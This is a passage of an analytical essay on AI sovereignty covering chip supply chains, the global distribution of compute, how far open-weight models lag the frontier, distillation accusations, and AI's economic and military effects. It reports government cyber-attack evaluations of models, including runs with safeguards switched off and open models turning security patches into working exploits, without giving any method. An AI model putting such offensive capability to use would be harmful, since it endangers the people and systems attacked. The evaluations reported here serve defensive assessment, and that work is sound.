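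Companies and the state can also gain power together. The Stimson Center argues that export controls and restricted releases concentrate control of AI in both a few companies and American agencies, and that officials can use the same tools for safety or to discipline a company that displeases them. A foreign government can sue a company over a broken contract or protest to Washington through its diplomats. Neither helps much when the company and the agency handle a matter in confidence, as they did for months with the cryptographic weaknesses, because the foreign government does not know about it.

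## Who controls each part of the AI supply chain

Foreign governments have had little say in the disputes between Washington and American AI companies, but those companies' chatbots depend on Dutch lithography machines, German optics, Taiwanese chip factories and Korean memory. Each view of AGI and sovereignty rests on assumptions about this supply chain, including how far its strongest members could do without the rest.

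Following one accelerator, such as Nvidia's B300, is the easiest way to see who depends on whom. Accelerators are processors designed for the huge amount of arithmetic that AI requires. The B300 costs roughly $40,000 and has two large "logic dies", the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and eight stacks of memory that feed them data.

Several governments may have jurisdiction over the same part of the supply chain. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains two of the grounds. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate what happens inside its borders, so France can inspect a data centre near Paris whoever runs it. Under the nationality principle, one basis for laws such as the US CLOUD Act, a state can give orders to its own companies abroad. The United States also applies its export rules to some foreign goods made with American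 technology. Whether any of these claims gives a government actual control depends on its power to enforce the claim and on how far the company cooperates.

### From minerals to a finished processor

Chipmaking starts with silicon, which only a few producers can purify enough. Their critical plants are in the United States, Germany and Japan, according to the World Economic Forum. Advanced chip factories also need gallium, germanium and antimony, as well as gases such as silane. The consultancy Deloitte identifies all of these as points of friction in the supply chain. China is the largest producer of the three minerals and has restricted exports of them. Each chip needs very little of these minerals, so manufacturers can keep stockpiles, but new mines and refineries take years to open.

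Factories then print billions of transistors onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns require lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all of these machines and charges roughly $380 million for each. It depends on two German companies that nobody can currently replace, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. The Chinese technology company Huawei hopes to do without them, and in May 2026 it presented a plan for 1.4-nanometre-class chips (a smaller number means more tightly packed transistors). According to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), success would contradict the industry consensus that mass production at 5 nanometres or below requires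 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Epoch AI says Huawei's long-term method is to stack layers of circuits so that an older process can match the density of a newer one. Huawei's first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030.

Nvidia designs the B300 in the United States. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with their own chips. Google's chips are now a serious alternative to Nvidia's. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Together they had as much computing power as 2 million H100s, an older Nvidia processor that analysts use as a unit of computing power. A customer who switched from Nvidia to Google would still depend on an American designer.

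Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates the B300 and almost every other leading AI chip. Insurance Journal (2026) puts TSMC's share of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking at 70%. Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips of all kinds, including those in phones, is 62%. Both figures understate how much AI depends on Taiwan.

The American government wants TSMC's plants in Arizona, which would be under US jurisdiction, to reduce dependence on Taiwan. The Arizona plants will lag a generation behind those in Taiwan, partly because engineers improve a process by running it for years. TSMC also aims to produce chips in the 1.6-nanometre class by 2028 and the 1.4-nanometre class by 2029, so a plant that reached today's best process in 2028 would already be out of date. If Taiwan were cut off, the Arizona plants could keep making their existing chips, but they would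 lose the research and experience needed to develop the next ones.

The B300 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips vertically so that data can move in and out very fast. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung are the main suppliers, followed by the American company Micron. HBM has become the most expensive part of an AI processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts HBM's share of component costs at about half at the start of 2024 and about two-thirds at the end of 2025.

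High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest part of the AI supply chain. In the second half of 2025, four American chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, took nearly all the world's HBM. All three HBM manufacturers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the ASML machines in them.

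The shortage has spread well beyond AI. HBM is the same basic kind of memory that phones and computers use, and the same three companies make most of both, so they can divert production from one to the other. In 2026 TSMC had about $1 billion worth of finished iPhone processors waiting because Apple's suppliers could not get enough memory to assemble the phones, according to TechSpot's *Tsmc articles*. A bottleneck in AI can therefore hurt a country that buys no accelerators.

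Finally, TSMC joins the logic dies and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step, called advanced packaging, was the tightest bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four American designers used nearly all of TSMC's capacity. TSMC expanded, and the shortage eased within about a year, although those designers still take 80 to 85% of the supply. But it is much easier for an experienced company to expand than for a new one to replace it. Logic dies from an American chip plant also need memory and packaging to become accelerators.

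### From the processor to an answer

An advanced American data centre can still need cheap Chinese parts. Finished accelerators go onto circuit boards inside servers, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) describes American dependence on Chinese circuit boards, which are used in electronics worldwide. The commission, which advises Congress, expects older kinds of chips to become another weakness as China expands production and drives competitors out of business.

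The state where a data centre is located has jurisdiction over it, and the operator's home state may also have a claim to jurisdiction based on the operator's nationality. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Companies can turn empty land into a working AI data centre in under two years.

Electricity is becoming a tighter limit on AI computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use. The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, the largest site in two years would need more than five times as much power as today's. Computing capacity at the largest site doubles faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

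*The Compute Coalition*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that cheap electricity matters less to data centres than a quick grid connection. In its model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its total value. Expensive chips lose value while a data centre waits to be connected. By this reasoning, European governments might attract more data centres by speeding up permits than by subsidising electricity, even though their power costs much more than America's. In a related analysis, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) warns that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are making the American lead fragile. The Gulf states are using their energy and capital to attract developers.

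Most users access AI accelerators through a cloud company. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of global exports of cloud computing. American and Chinese laws on access to data apply to each country's providers wherever they operate, and the European Union is considering rules that would offer several levels of protection from both sets of laws for sensitive work. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* argues that more protection would mean higher costs and, for a time, less capable services.

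The last link is the model. American and Chinese developers account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to an analysis by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database. A 2025 evidence review by Negele and colleagues found that European developers were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The leading developers rent computing power from other companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google.

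The links differ greatly in how quickly a buyer could replace the main supplier. The times below are rough judgements, and they assume that other suppliers are willing to sell:

| Link | Time to replace the main supplier | Governments with the most direct reach |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, germanium and antimony | Several years for new mines or refineries | China |
| EUV lithography | Probably beyond 2030 | Netherlands; Germany for optics and lasers; United States through its technology |
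| Chip design | Months to move between American designers; many years to match them | United States |
| Advanced fabrication | Several years, with a plant that starts a generation behind | Taiwan; United States for the Arizona plants |
| High-bandwidth memory | Not before 2028 in large quantities | South Korea; United States for Micron |
| Advanced packaging | Several years for a newcomer | Taiwan |
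| Data centre and power | Up to two years, or longer where the grid is full | Host state; operator's home state |
| Cloud | Weeks or months, if the software runs on several clouds | Provider's home state; host state |
| Model | Days or weeks for many applications | Developer's home state |

The parts of the AI supply chain that would take longest to replace are near its start, where the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are strong. The United States dominates the parts where being cut off could do harm soonest.

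### Where AI compute is, and who owns it

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. These October 2026 figures are from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and are based on customs and production records. Negele and colleagues put Europe's share at 5%. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres appear to have less computing power combined than the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

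Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips. Ownership doesn't always match location, since American companies own many chips abroad and many chips in the United States belong to someone else. The ownership figures leave out chips smuggled into China, which by Epoch AI's median estimate had the computing power of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total.

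A country can host a data centre without having the only legal claim on it. Richardson and colleagues examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects said to involve AI, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% of all the projects by value, though this figure is probably too low because China publishes little about its projects.

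If American companies also operate 48% of the compute outside the two producer states, the United States has some legal reach over another 9% of the world's supply, for a total of about 81%. This is only a rough illustration because the data end in 2024, investment is an imperfect measure of computing power, and Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operator for 36% of the investment. They began their search by asking an AI search tool about "sovereign compute projects" in each country, so they may have missed ordinary commercial data centres. Even so, American companies were prominent in the kind of project governments often build to gain independence.

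### Three tests of compute sovereignty

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, offer a more careful way to say whether a country controls its compute. The three researchers, all with ties to the University of Oxford, apply three tests:

1. Is the AI compute on the country's territory?
2. Do domestic companies own the data centres?
3. Do domestic companies supply the accelerators?

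One study covered nine large public cloud providers, three American, three Chinese and three European, which together have about 70% of the global market. These companies had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of connected data centres, and 132 of the regions had AI accelerators. Those 132 regions were in only 33 countries, so most countries had none. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* adds that nine of the 33 had hardware suitable only for running models, not training them.

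Brazil is the only South American country that passes the first test. Its courts and inspectors can therefore reach the machines, and its customers can keep their data in the country. It fails the second test because all nine providers are foreign. An American provider in São Paulo has to obey Brazilian law, but the US government can also give it orders. Brazil also fails the third test, since most of the accelerators in the study came from Nvidia and none came from a Brazilian company. If Brazil bought every data centre on its territory, it would pass the second test, but the United States could still stop Nvidia from selling it new chips.

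Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries pass the second test. Hawkins and colleagues studied only large providers, and they acknowledge that counting small local ones might improve other countries' results. They also warn that a country that attracts data centres to make its supply of compute more secure has to provide energy, water and land for them. Which test matters most depends on what a government wants. A privacy regulator may care mainly about location, whereas a defence ministry that fears a cutoff should care more about ownership.

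The study counts regions rather than computing power, so it makes compute look more evenly spread than it is. The EU had 27 of the 132 regions and the United States had 26, or about a fifth each. Yet by the estimates above, the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and Europe about 5%. An American region can contain far more accelerators than a European one, and many of the largest American data centres are not part of a public cloud.

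The third test also covers only the company that sells the accelerator. The United States passes it because Nvidia is American, even though Nvidia cannot make its processors without TSMC, ASML and Korean memory. No country would pass a fourth test based on who manufactures the chips and their main components.

### How the United States and China depend on others

If Taiwan stopped supplying chips, American data centres would keep running, but their operators would soon have far less computing power than they had planned, because the industry is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a company planned to grow its total compute at that rate, a year without new chips would leave it with only 40% of its target.

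South Korea could do similar damage by withholding memory. Micron would give the United States some protection, but American designers already use nearly all the HBM that Micron and the two Korean companies make. A halt in ASML's deliveries would do damage more slowly, because TSMC and Samsung could keep using the machines they have. It would mainly limit how fast they could expand and move to better chips.

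China's difficulties start further back in the chain. Its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's EUV machines because of export controls, so it uses older machines. American Affairs reports that SMIC is pushing these beyond their intended capabilities and often gets low and inconsistent yields, meaning many chips on a wafer do not work. Epoch AI expects SMIC's transistors to be about half as dense as TSMC's until 2030.

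Memory is an even tighter limit for now. A teardown of Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled in foreign parts, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's output that year will equal the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's share could stay near 1% through 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

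The position is less one-sided across the whole economy. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China's protected home market and vast production capacity give it a scale that the United States cannot match without allies. But Chinese industry also needs imported chips, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. A crisis over Taiwan would hurt both countries and the rest of the world, because industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of the world's economic output, worth almost $6 trillion.

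China's dependence on foreign suppliers is more dangerous than that of the United States. The United States gets its most important parts from friendly countries, and the main threat to its Taiwanese supply comes from a third country. China needs parts from America's partners, which have already agreed to withhold some of them. American policy therefore relies on keeping those partners, and a dispute with the Netherlands or South Korea could hurt the United States more than the same dispute would hurt most other countries.

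### When a chokepoint gives leverage

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea hold chokepoints in the supply chain, but these give them leverage over the two producer states only if they can bear the cost of using them. Suppose a small country bans exports of a vital component and loses €20 million a day, while the country it wants to influence loses €100 million a day. If the other economy is twenty times as large, the small country is losing four times as much relative to its income.

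Timing may also put the Netherlands at a disadvantage. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports, the company would lose sales immediately, but its customers could keep printing chips with the machines they already own. They would have months or years to look for alternatives and pressure the Dutch government. By contrast, an American order to a cloud company or a model developer would do harm the same day.

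A large country can also retaliate through other dependencies. Dutch ministries and companies, for example, use American cloud services and AI models. Taiwan depends on American weapons and political support, so it could hardly use TSMC to blackmail Washington. Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe's main strategic levers give it only limited influence.

A chokepoint can be valuable to a country that never closes it. The United States has a strong interest in protecting Taiwan and South Korea partly because it needs their factories. The memory manufacturers have used the shortage to get higher prices and offers of investment, without making any political threat. It is much harder for a government to use that commercial strength to change another government's policy, because the companies' owners and workers bear the losses while their own government hopes to gain.

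Market shares are also a poor measure of how much a cutoff would limit a country's freedom to govern itself. A cutoff would cause very different problems for Brazil and a country with identical results on all three Oxford tests if one used AI to run its hospitals and the other used it mainly to write advertisements.

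## Does a lead in AI last, and does it become power over others?

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and according to Epoch AI, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. This lead gives Washington power over other states only if it lasts long enough to use and better models make a country much richer or stronger in war. People who think AGI will be decisive and people who doubt it disagree mainly about these two conditions.

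### How far behind the followers are

Analysts usually measure the gap as the time since a leading model first reached the follower's score on a set of tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for 3 December 2026, using a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that covers several years of models. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government that refuses to run Chinese models must therefore accept a lag about three months longer.

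Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Its lag has grown by a day each day since, as any model's does until someone publishes a better one. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days, so the followers have kept pace without steadily catching up. In *Prediction*, Dborin extrapolated an earlier trend and expected an open-weight model to reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. Raschka counted a lag of 93 days for that date.

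Other estimates are mostly similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can finish. But *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. Raschka also compares only publicly available models, and American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

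Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" in April 2026, since the best American model led by just 2.7%. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. The two findings are compatible, because a small difference in score can take months to make up. On 3 December, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 8% less than the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, but was still three months behind.

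### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

The gap is wider in cyberattack, where states compete directly. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It covers Kimi K3, which Moonshot released before Kimi K3.1 Pro.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The stages range from crashing the software to running any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). They achieved full control on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

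The other test was the simulated company network in which Kimi K3 got about halfway through a 32-step attack. The network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through it. Each model had ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed the attack once, and the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times. Even one success in ten is dangerous, because if the odds were the same on other networks, an attacker who tried ten of them would have a 65% chance of getting through at least one.

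The comparison has several limits. The simulated network had no defenders. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the testers could run.

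In May, Dario Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled American models on general benchmarks, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented this as a sign of how quickly the American lead could shrink. The joint tests, published five days after that article, suggest that Amodei was roughly right about how far China lagged in cyberattack capabilities.

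The followers have improved quickly since then, but so have the leaders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a similar lag for GLM-5.3. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better security, though neither model completed the hardest one.

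Mythos 5 is one of two models that the US government barred foreigners from using in June. By this measure, anyone with enough chips could download and run a comparable model five months later. A state that lost access would have been seriously behind for those months, but not permanently.

### Distillation and the American accusations

Followers can stay close partly because the leaders sell access to their models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a great many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Answers that include the reasoning behind them are especially useful. The developer gets some of the results of expensive research without repeating it.

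Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, transfers some abilities better than others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems, and a much smaller model distilled from it scored 92.8%. On difficult science questions, the small model scored only 49.1%, against 71.5% for R1. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of broad ability by a factor of several. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so distillation alone would probably not have closed the gap. Distillation is also much more useful for catching up with a leading developer than for overtaking it.

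In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026) alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get around geographic restrictions.

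The alleged quantity would have been useful, since Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. The agencies go further and call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. In November, Reuters quoted an American official who also considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

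Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some evidence on who is right. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot could have collected the data before then, however, which weakens this evidence. Moonshot credits the earlier Kimi K3 to its own architecture. She Zongming also acknowledges that Chinese developers had released no comparable flagship model for over two months, as one would expect if the defences had hurt them.

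The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at writing exploits. This is plausible because a developer can copy only the answers it can get, and American models often refuse to help with hacking. By the same reasoning, Moonshot could not easily have copied the hacking ability of Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, yet it had a comparable model within months. Some of that model's hacking ability may have come from general programming skill, which American companies do sell, but distillation is unlikely to explain all of it.

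A clearer test would be for American companies to withhold their best models from the public for a year or more. If Chinese developers depend mainly on distillation, their lag should grow well beyond its usual range. If the lag stays at a few months, most of their progress must come from their own research or from ideas that spread in other ways, such as through published papers and researchers who change jobs.

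### Whether AI research could make the gap wider

The main reason to expect a longer lead is that AI might speed up its own development. To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write code, run an experiment on expensive chips, interpret the result and decide what to try next. AI already does much of the coding. If coding takes 40% of the researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole process runs only about 1.6 times as fast, because the other 60% takes as long as before. For a much larger gain, AI would also have to choose good experiments, and the laboratory would need enough chips to run them.

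The second requirement favours the leaders. Epoch AI points out that companies with more compute can run more of the best AI systems as researchers, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026 it thought the benefit from AI researchers was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years.

Measuring the lead in days could miss part of this change. Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader's research doubles in speed. If the follower cannot copy or match the speed-up, after one year it will be eight months behind by Raschka's method, but it would need sixteen months at its own pace to reach the level the leader has reached by then. If the follower instead gets the same speed-up four months after the leader, it stays four months behind, but the leader now makes twice as much progress in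 those months. If four months of automated research produced what used to take ten years, a follower only four months behind could have AI far inferior to the leader's.

There are signs of faster progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index of general ability rose steadily by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, above that trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, had scored 159. The 15-point rise took less than seven months, compared with about a year at the earlier rate, though each score is uncertain by several points. This doesn't prove that AI caused the faster progress, because developers were also adding compute rapidly.

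Evidence from inside the laboratories that AI can do their work is stronger for routine tasks than for those requiring judgement. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the month before, and that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. This does not imply an equal increase in the speed of research. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development work in August is more relevant, though less certain.

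AI does best where success is easy to score. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small models, such as deception and flattery, and that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Choosing what to work on is harder for AI. When Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two safety proposals, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. In a November repeat of the test, two newer models scored near chance and another scored below it. If choosing AI experiments is like choosing safety proposals, people will remain a bottleneck for longer than you would expect from the coding figures.

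The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expects that bottleneck to disappear soon. In its November 2026 update, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In their previous forecast, the author with the shortest timeline had given a 50% chance of automated AI research before 2029. Negele and colleagues, whose review ended in November 2025, thought AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier.

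The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. It also relies heavily on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If that estimate is too high, or if a shortage of chips or judgement limits the gains, automated research could take much longer to arrive. The forecast date could also be right without one country gaining a lasting lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of Fable 5.1 in about two months, and a follower with a good enough open-weight model could automate its own research too, although with fewer chips.

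An outside audit could show whether the leaders are pulling away. Auditors could measure how long several laboratories take to make a fixed improvement with a fixed amount of compute, with and without AI systems doing research. If AI sped up this work by a large and growing amount, and the gap in ability between the leaders and the rest widened over several releases, that would support the view that AGI is decisive. A gap that kept closing after each release would count against it.

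### From better models to a larger economy

Even a lasting lead in AI must produce something, such as faster economic growth, to become power over others. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and AGI lets one grow by 10% a year while the other grows by 2%. The ratio of the first economy's size to the second's then rises by about 7.8% a year (1.10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 1.078), so the first is about 2.1 times as large after ten years and about 4.5 times as large after twenty.

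That would be an enormous shift, but it would not automatically end the smaller country's sovereignty. The American economy is already about six times the size of Germany's, and Germany still writes its own laws and sets its own taxes. The calculation also assumes that the second country gets no benefit from AGI for the whole period. The result changes a great deal if it catches up:

| What happens | Size of the first economy relative to the second after 10 years | After 20 years |
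|---|---|---|
| The first grows 10% a year, the second 2% | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| The second also reaches 10% growth, but five years later | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The second also reaches 10% growth, but four months later | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Given the lags analysts measured in 2026, the economic advantage would be about 3%. A government could turn a short technical lead into economic dominance only if it stopped others from using the technology or if other countries took much longer to adopt it. Jeffrey Ding and *AI as Normal Technology* both argue that slow adoption is likely, but that it would probably hold back the leader too.

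More extreme scenarios need much faster growth. In one scenario from the Forethought essay, the United States produces 99% of the world's output. It now produces roughly a quarter, so reaching 99% would take about 75 years if its economy grew by 10% a year and the rest of the world's grew by 2%. Reaching it in ten years would require the American economy to grow by about 80% a year.

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much smaller economic gains from AI. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) assumes that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If automation saved about 14% of the cost of those tasks, productivity would rise by about 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the early studies behind it covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He estimates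 that GDP would correspondingly rise by around 1%, so a country that kept the entire gain to itself would end the decade about 1% ahead.

Acemoglu wrote before AI agents could finish a day's programming, and his estimate of the share of exposed tasks that companies could profitably automate now looks low. But even if companies automated every exposed task, his calculation would give only about 2.9% over ten years. Growth near 10% a year would require AI to do most kinds of work or greatly speed up science. Acemoglu left out scientific breakthroughs because he did not expect them to have large effects within a decade. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 would therefore reject his premises, even if they accepted his arithmetic.

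American statistics for 2026 do not yet show an AGI-like boom. In November the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but Axios attributed the upward revision in that figure to consumer spending and to investment driven by the AI build-out. Building data centres adds to GDP whether or not the models they run later raise productivity.

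These figures fit Acemoglu's estimate but cannot confirm it. His predicted gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, and AI, like computers, may take years to raise measured productivity. Several years of US productivity growth above 5% would be strong evidence against his estimate. But it would show that leading in AI made a country dominant only if growth stayed low in countries using slightly older models. If those countries boomed too, AGI would have made the world richer without making the leader much more powerful relative to everyone else.

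### From better models to military advantage

Military advantage could come sooner, because a government can put one technology to use before the rest of the economy adopts it. A RAND team that included Zachary Burdette tried to work out where AI would matter in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), published in January. It examined four competitions:

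- **Quantity versus quality:** whether large numbers of weapons beat a few very good ones.
- **Hiding versus finding:** whether forces can avoid detection.
- **Centralised versus decentralised command:** whether headquarters or local commanders should make decisions.
- **Cyber offence versus cyber defence:** whether attackers can break into networks faster than defenders can protect them.

The team recommends that American forces look for ways to use AI to support mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which senior officers set the goal and let subordinates decide how to reach it. The team's preliminary assessment suggests that the United States might have to change important parts of how it traditionally fights.

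None of these recommendations clearly favours the country with the best model. Mass depends on factories, where China is strong. A smaller state could use an open-weight model to coordinate cheap decoys and confuse a more advanced opponent. A new aircraft or warship also takes many years to design and build, so a lead of a few months would be gone long before the weapon entered service, unless AI sped up manufacturing as well as design.

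Cyber operations are the main exception, because an agency can use a new model the day it arrives. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one from eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. But attackers do not always need a frontier model. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six versions of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000.

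The value of a cyber lead may therefore be mostly defensive. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with the best models can fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. A country without access to those models gets less of that time, or none, but its hospitals and power grids face the same attackers once open-weight models catch up. This is a clearer loss of strategic autonomy than losing a few points of economic growth, and it could happen without AGI. Researchers could test whether early access protects countries by comparing how often similar attacks succeed in those with and without it.

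The largest military question is still whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner thought it could, while Fearon doubted that any government would risk a strike that had to work almost perfectly the first time. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons, each hidden in a different place, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each weapon.

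This assumes that the attacker's failures are independent. They may not be, and that could help either side. A new sensor that could detect submarines throughout the ocean could expose them all at once, while an unexpected decoy could fool every AI-guided interceptor. Smaller nuclear powers also have fewer places to hide their weapons. Britain always keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, and if only one is on patrol, an attacker that has already disabled the boats in port has only one left to find. Even a 90% chance of sinking it would leave a 10% chance of nuclear retaliation, which is a grave risk for any attacker but gives Britain less assurance than a large arsenal would.

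Neither side can test this openly, because a government that learned to track submarines would keep it secret. The best available evidence would be how nuclear states behave. If they kept more submarines at sea, moved their missiles more often or built many more warheads, and gave AI-enabled detection as the reason, that would suggest they doubted that their weapons would stay hidden. They could be wrong, but a government that doubts its deterrent is easier to coerce even if the deterrent would work.

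## Does cutting off supply give lasting power?

A state that leads in AI can pressure others by refusing to sell them chips and models, without having to outgrow their economies or defeat them in war. How long the pressure lasts depends on how soon they can do without those products. Economists and political scientists developed theories about this long before AI, and governments have cut off supplies often enough to test those theories.

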